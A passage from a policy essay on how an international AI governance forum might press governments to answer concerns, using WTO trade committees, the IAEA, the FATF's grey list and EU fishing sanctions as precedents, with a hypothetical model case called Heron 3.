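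START I suggests that rival states can settle some disputes. Each side could inspect the other's missile sites, and a joint commission of diplomats, military officials and technical experts met in private, typically several times a year. Wasil and colleagues report that the two governments resolved their disputes under the treaty through the commission and other diplomatic channels. But rivalry can still seriously disrupt such arrangements. Under a later treaty, New START, Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

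Six cases are too few to show which of the four points matters most, especially because the points tend to occur together. For example, when a state accuses a rival of bad faith, it is usually over something the rival has hidden, so the facts are also hard to check. The safest conclusion is that questioning works best when a government can fix the problem without admitting wrongdoing and others can see that it has been fixed.

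### Which AI commitments are like nuclear safety

Several frontier AI commitments would suit regular reports like those on nuclear safety. A government could report which authority supervises its developers, which safety standards it has recognised, whether its whistleblower channel is open, and which test results its AI institute has published. Other members could send written questions about any of these without alleging a breach. A government with a poor answer could promise to improve before the next report, and outsiders could see most of the improvements.

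Such reports would have to come more often than every three years, since developers replace their models quickly. One a year, with a short update when a developer releases a major new model, might be about right. The questions would also be harder to judge, because AI evaluators still disagree about what a good safety test is, whereas nuclear regulators had decades of shared engineering experience when their reviews began. Governments may also be less willing to share mistakes about AI than about nuclear plants, because AI developers in different countries compete for the same customers, while nuclear plants mainly serve their own national grids.

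Other questions would be closer to weapons allegations. One state might claim that another had concealed a serious incident, helped a developer hide a dangerous capability, or secretly used a model without safeguards to attack foreign computer systems. An admission would do the accused state great harm, and its government or foreign spies would hold the evidence. If the two states were the United States and China, the dispute would probably resemble the exchange over Navalny, with prompt replies, counter-accusations, and other governments mostly siding with their friends.

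States could raise concerns about shutdown mechanisms as questions or as accusations. A state could ask when another's regulator last watched a developer halt a model during training and what the test showed, much as it might ask about a nuclear plant's emergency generators. If it instead said that the developer had faked the test with the government's help, it would be making an accusation that the forum probably couldn't resolve. Similarly, for incident reports, every member could state how many it received in the past year and how many it passed on, which would be less provocative than asking one government what it was hiding.

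This division won't always work for AI. The nuclear reviews leave out military sites, but an AI forum could not separate civil from military uses so cleanly, because an army or intelligence agency may use the same model as a hospital. A routine question about how a company tests that model could touch on secret work, and the answering state might react as if it faced a weapons allegation. The forum could reduce this risk by limiting routine reports to the model versions that companies sell to the public. That would leave out models that developers use only internally, some of which are more capable than anything on sale, so governments would need to agree separately on what to report about those.

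## What can be done when a concern goes unanswered

Russia answered the questions about Navalny on time but conceded nothing. In the third ending of the Heron 3 case, Estmere stopped replying. A WTO member treated this way over a trade rule can start a legal case. A serious objection to copying trade concerns for AI is that they may work only because members have this option. If so, an AI forum without it would lack what makes governments take the questions seriously.

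### How a WTO dispute works

A WTO dispute begins with a written request for consultations. If the two governments haven't settled within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, usually of three people, to decide whether the disputed measure breaks WTO rules. Until December 2019, either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven members, three of whom heard each case. WTO members adopt the final report unless all of them object, including the winner, so the loser can't block it. The loser has a reasonable period to comply. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

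Retaliation is worth much less to a small country than to a large one. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling and received permission to retaliate for up to $21 million. It traded too little with the United States for tariffs to do any damage. The WTO then let it suspend its obligations to protect American films and music, but Holzer reports that it still struggled to use this right.

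### Why so few concerns become cases

Members raised 548 TBT concerns between 1995 and 2017, and 15 of them, under 3%, led to formal cases. Those 15 concerns produced 20 requests for consultations because several governments can bring cases over one measure. Members brought 54 cases with a TBT element in all, and most had never been raised as concerns in the committee (35 by Holzer's count, 32 by that of Cassehgari Posada and colleagues). Wolfe, however, cites Karttunen's finding that up to two-thirds of the SPS and TBT matters in formal cases had been concerns first, so the share raised first as concerns depends on which disputes one includes.

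The low share of concerns that became disputes could mean that talking is enough. A government has little reason to start a dispute over an unclear paragraph once the other government has explained it. Of the 535 concerns that did not become disputes, 475 had been off the agenda for at least two years when Cassehgari Posada and colleagues checked, and members had stopped raising 82% of those within a year. Some members had presumably given up, but many probably got an answer.

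The share would also be low if governments changed their rules only because of the threat of a case. A government that expects to lose at the WTO has a strong reason to change its rule before anyone files a case. The more effective the threat, the fewer cases there would be, so the 3% share isn't enough to settle the argument.

Horn and colleagues argue that people who look only at formal disputes underestimate how much conflict the WTO resolves, and that committee work significantly helps to defuse it. A good reason to agree is that officials in committee can bargain over details without deciding who broke the law. Wolfe, citing Lang and Scott, adds that a government may also learn in committee of another way to solve its regulatory problem, which it would not learn from a threat of legal action.

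Wolfe describes the system as a pyramid. From 1995 to early 2019, the base was 34,000 TBT notifications, the middle was 580 concerns, and the top was six disputes that reached an Appellate Body report. The pattern is similar elsewhere in the WTO. In the year to mid-October 2019, members raised 230 concerns outside the TBT and SPS committees, while only 29 panels began work.

The pyramid shows how large each layer is but not why. Wolfe suggests that the prospect of embarrassing questions might push officials to draft rules properly as effectively as the threat of a dispute. But he also says that a question implies a dispute could follow, which may help those officials persuade their colleagues. An official in an AI ministry could use only the argument about embarrassment.

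Of the 32 disputes that had skipped the committee, 20 went no further than consultations, compared with four of the 22 that had started as concerns. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues conclude that the concerns that became disputes were particularly hard to settle. That is plausible, but the 20 cases also suggest that filing a case often ends a disagreement that nobody had tried to settle in committee, though some of those complainants may have lost interest.

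In Grant and Arita's SPS figures, the settlement rates for concerns raised by the EU and the United States, which can both sue and retaliate, are only two to six percentage points above the average. The gap should be much larger if the threat of suits and retaliation mattered most. The comparison is rough, since small countries may choose easier concerns or get a large country to join them, but it suggests that talking achieves a good deal without much of a threat behind it.

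Most likely, discussion settles most misunderstandings and oversights, and the threat of further action matters more when a government has broken a rule on purpose. This is a drawback for an AI forum, because deliberate violations are the ones it would most need to correct.

### What happened after the Appellate Body stopped working

The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body because it believes the tribunal exceeded its powers. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear an appeal. Its revival looks unlikely, since the United States has now blocked the selection of new members for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the empty tribunal, which stops the ruling from becoming binding. The United States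 did so in January 2023 after a panel ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

Members use the WTO's dispute system less than they did, but they haven't abandoned it. They filed about 40 new cases in 2018 and 20 in 2019, then about ten or fewer in each of the next five years. On 24 November 2026, Brazil requested a panel on additional US duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

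If concerns depended entirely on the threat of a case, then once that threat weakened, members should have lost interest in raising them, or the states answering them should have conceded less, leaving more old concerns on the agenda. The table compares some figures from before and after December 2019.

| Measure | Before | After | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| New TBT concerns in a year | 37 on average, 2008 to 2017 | 40 in 2025 | Holzer; Business and Maritime West Africa |
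| TBT concerns at a November meeting | 57 in 2017 | 79 in 2026 | Holzer; WTO |
| TBT concerns in a year, including repeats | 178 in 2017 | 201 in the year to September 2025, perhaps on a different count | Holzer; WTO |
| SPS concerns that members reported as fully resolved | 146 from 1995 to 2015, or about 7 a year | 41 in 2024 | Holzer; Food Safety News |

Members still raise new TBT concerns about as often as before, so they clearly haven't lost interest. The longer agenda consists mostly of repeats. Repeats were already increasing while the Appellate Body was still hearing appeals, so the longer agenda doesn't necessarily mean that answering states have become more stubborn. Counting repeats, TBT concerns rose from 78 in 2007 to 178 in 2017, much faster than they have since.

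The SPS agenda grew later and more suddenly. Food Safety News' *Rising trade talks keep WTO members busy* (2025) reports 56 concerns at the June 2025 meeting and 71 that November. *WTO food safety members debate 12 new trade concerns* (2026), from the same outlet, reports 76 by March 2026, twelve of them new. This rise came more than five years after the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals, so the paralysis is unlikely to be the main cause. The general rise in trade conflict is a more likely cause, since the WTO describes sharply higher tariffs and greater uncertainty in 2025.

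The evidence on settlement is weaker. The 41 resolutions reported in 2024 make a collapse in settlements unlikely, but some may be old settlements that members reported late. By early 2018, TBT members had reported only one outcome, a partial resolution over Ecuador's vehicle safety rules, so a comparison with that period is impossible. There is no published figure for the share of concerns settled before and after December 2019.

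Some members still face the threat of a case from each other, because in 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. Japan joined the interim arrangement in 2023 and Britain in 2025, but the United States and India have stayed out. A researcher could compare concerns between two participants with concerns about a country outside the arrangement. If the threat matters, concerns between participants should have been settled more often than the others since 2020.

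Members also have more rules to complain about. They sent about twice as many TBT notifications in 2025 as in 2017, so new concerns fell as a share of notifications, from about 1.0% to about 0.8%. The committee's revised procedure of 2018 also made concerns easier to prepare. Governments may also be turning to the committees because little else at the WTO works. In October 2026, Norway's ambassador said of the organisation's negotiations, "Are we stuck? Yes," according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

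Members have therefore kept raising concerns with a much weaker court behind them. Panels still hear disputes, however, and each TBT obligation is as binding as it was in 2018, whereas in AI there would be no court and no binding rules.

### Ministers, mediators and technical findings

The governments that matter most in AI are unlikely to accept a court soon, so a forum would have to find other ways to pressure a state that doesn't answer.

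An unanswered concern could be referred to ministers, because a junior diplomat can ignore a question more easily than a minister who has to sit beside the person asking it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a strong version of this power to refer a concern upward. It can't punish anyone itself, but its board can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board did this after inspectors found that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations. Sanctions followed, and eventually the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The United States left that agreement in 2018.

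The main weakness of referral is that ministers may be no more able to agree than their officials. WTO ministers ended their conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 without a final declaration. In the Security Council, the United States and China can veto any action against themselves. A referral in an AI forum should therefore require only that the concern appear on the ministers' agenda, and the answering state should not be able to remove it.

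Mediation is a gentler option, and the SPS Committee already offers it between meetings. In 2002 Thailand and the Philippines took a complaint about access to the EU market for canned tuna to a mediator, and after the mediator's advisory opinion the EU let in more of their tuna on better terms. As of 2018, Holzer knew of no other mediation at the WTO. Nobody had yet used the SPS procedure either, although the prospect of using it may have helped settle one concern. In October 2015 Nigeria said it was ready to use the procedure over Mexico's measures on hibiscus flowers, and the two countries had settled by the next meeting.

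Mediation needs the consent of both sides, so it can't help when a government refuses to talk. It suits a government that wants to give way without appearing to. Estmere's institute, for example, might have welcomed a mediator who could propose publishing everything except the cyber section.

For a technical finding, the forum would ask independent experts a question of fact, such as whether a developer had run the tests described in its safety report. WTO panels consult experts in a similar way. When Canada challenged France's asbestos ban, the panel heard from four scientists, and the ban survived. An expert finding can help the answering state as well as embarrass it, so an honest government has a reason to accept one.

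A state or company could refuse to give experts access, and they can't report on what they haven't seen. The forum could ask evaluators who already work inside the company, but they may be contractually barred from reporting to foreign governments. A finding also doesn't force anyone to act. Russia, for example, rejected the laboratory results on Navalny.

### Public listing and the Financial Action Task Force

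The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is probably the most useful precedent for a forum without a court. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing too. It isn't based on a treaty and can't fine anyone. Governments assess each other against its standards, and a country with serious gaps normally gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees a plan of action with it. The FATF also keeps a shorter "black list", which includes North Korea and Iran, and asks governments to take stronger measures against the countries on it. It updates both lists three times a year.

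The pressure comes mainly from banks. They look more closely at customers and payments from a listed country, which makes business there slower and more expensive. Some are legally required to do so, because the EU requires extra checks on dealings with countries on its own high-risk list, which draws on the FATF's.

There is fairly good evidence that listing changes what governments do. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's gross domestic product. That is a very large effect, and listed countries often have other economic problems that are hard to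 separate from the listing. Passing a law is also easier than catching money launderers, so a country can improve its laws enough to leave the list without reducing money laundering much.

FATF membership doesn't protect a country from being listed. Turkey, a member, was on the grey list from October 2021 to June 2024. The United States has never been on it. In 2016 FATF assessors gave the United States the lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but one failure of that kind isn't enough for a listing. Nobody knows whether a listing would work against the United States, because almost every international bank needs its currency.

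An AI forum would have no banks to act on its list of governments that supervise their developers badly. Hospitals, insurers and investors might pay attention to the list, but they have no duty to check it, and many couldn't easily change their AI supplier. Governments could create such a duty by requiring public bodies to consult the list before they buy a model. Without that duty, the list would have an effect mostly through press coverage.

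A simpler list could still be worthwhile. The secretariat would publish every concern that had passed its deadline without a written answer, naming the state, the promise and the number of days overdue. Publication would need no vote, so no government could block it, and the secretariat would not have to judge which countries are dangerous. The list's main weakness is that a state could get off it by sending an empty reply. The secretariat could print the reply next to the concern so readers could compare them.

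### Market access, procurement and shared benefits

Governments could also penalize a lapse by limiting what the answering state's companies may sell. The EU does this to combat illegal fishing. It gives a "yellow card" to a country that fails to control the practice and, if nothing improves, a "red card" that bans imports of the country's catch. Thailand received a yellow card in April 2015. It rewrote its fishing laws and tightened its monitoring of boats, and the EU withdrew the warning in January 2019.

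The EU can threaten to ban Thai fish because it can buy fish elsewhere. But only a few companies make frontier AI models, so a country that banned the best ones would hurt its own businesses. The threat would be more credible if it covered only one use, such as government contracts, or if the EU, Japan and Britain acted together. Even then, a ban on models from a particular country would probably break trade rules against discrimination, and the exporting state could raise it in the TBT Committee. A safer rule would require the same thing of every model, such as a published evaluation, and let a banned model back in as soon as its evaluation was published.

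Finally, a forum could withdraw benefits it gives its members. The IAEA helps its members with the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and the OPCW does the same for chemistry. Wasil and colleagues report that the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights after Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. An AI forum might share test methods, train officials or arrange for members' institutes to evaluate new models before release, and it could stop doing so for a state that wouldn't answer a concern.

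However, the states with leading AI companies would supply most of these benefits. If the forum cut American officials off from shared evaluations, the other members would probably lose more than the United States. Some benefits should never be withdrawn. For example, a state that hasn't answered a question about a missing report should still be warned that an AI agent is attacking hospitals, because the patients aren't responsible for their government's failure to answer.

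### Which steps would work, and what they would cost

The United States and China are the hardest cases, because they have the most important developers and need anyone else's approval least. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each step would influence such a state, and whether it would discourage governments from joining or answering frankly.

| Step | Effect on a state with leading AI companies | Effect on joining and frankness |
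|---|---|---|
| Referral to ministers | Some, if it values the meeting | Little |
| Mediation | Useful if it already wants a way out | Little, and confidential talks may help |
| Independent technical finding | Fairly strong if the experts have access | Companies may restrict access |
| List of overdue answers | Modest, mostly through the press | More replies, some of them empty |
| List of badly supervised countries | Weak unless buyers must act on it | Likely to discourage joining |
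| Market access or procurement conditions | The strongest, if several large markets act together | Likely to discourage joining and make answers more guarded |
| Withdrawal of shared benefits | Weak, since it supplies many of them | Discourages mainly states that need the benefits |

The steps most likely to influence a powerful state would thus mostly also discourage it from joining. The FATF partly avoids this problem by listing countries that never joined. An AI forum could not do this as easily, because a state outside it may have made no promise that others could hold it to. Governments can still set conditions for their own markets, however, and these apply to foreign companies whether or not their home state belongs to the forum. It would make sense to leave such conditions to individual governments rather than include them in the forum's rules. The United States might then join a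 committee that only asks questions, though it would know that the EU could use its answers when regulating American companies.

Frankness is harder to protect. TBT members once tried to agree on a list of voluntary good practices for regulators. They failed because some feared the list would influence how judges interpreted members' obligations, according to Holzer. If a voluntary list caused that much worry, an admission that a ministry had failed to supervise a developer would cause far more. The forum should therefore penalize states for failing to answer, not for admitting problems. If a state reports a lapse itself and gives a date for correcting it, the forum should keep that state off any list until the date has passed.

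In the third ending of the Heron 3 case, Estmere would appear on the list of overdue answers on 17 July 2027, the day after its deadline. At the October meeting the chair would offer a mediator. If Estmere had still said nothing by February 2028, the concern would go to ministers, and Corvania could ask for an expert opinion on whether the cyber findings really prevented publication of the rest. By then the developer would have replaced Heron 3, so for a short-lived model, the pressure to answer would have to come mainly from the list and the offer of mediation. Corvania and its five supporters could also stop buying the developer's models for their public services, but they might decide they needed the new model too much to do so.
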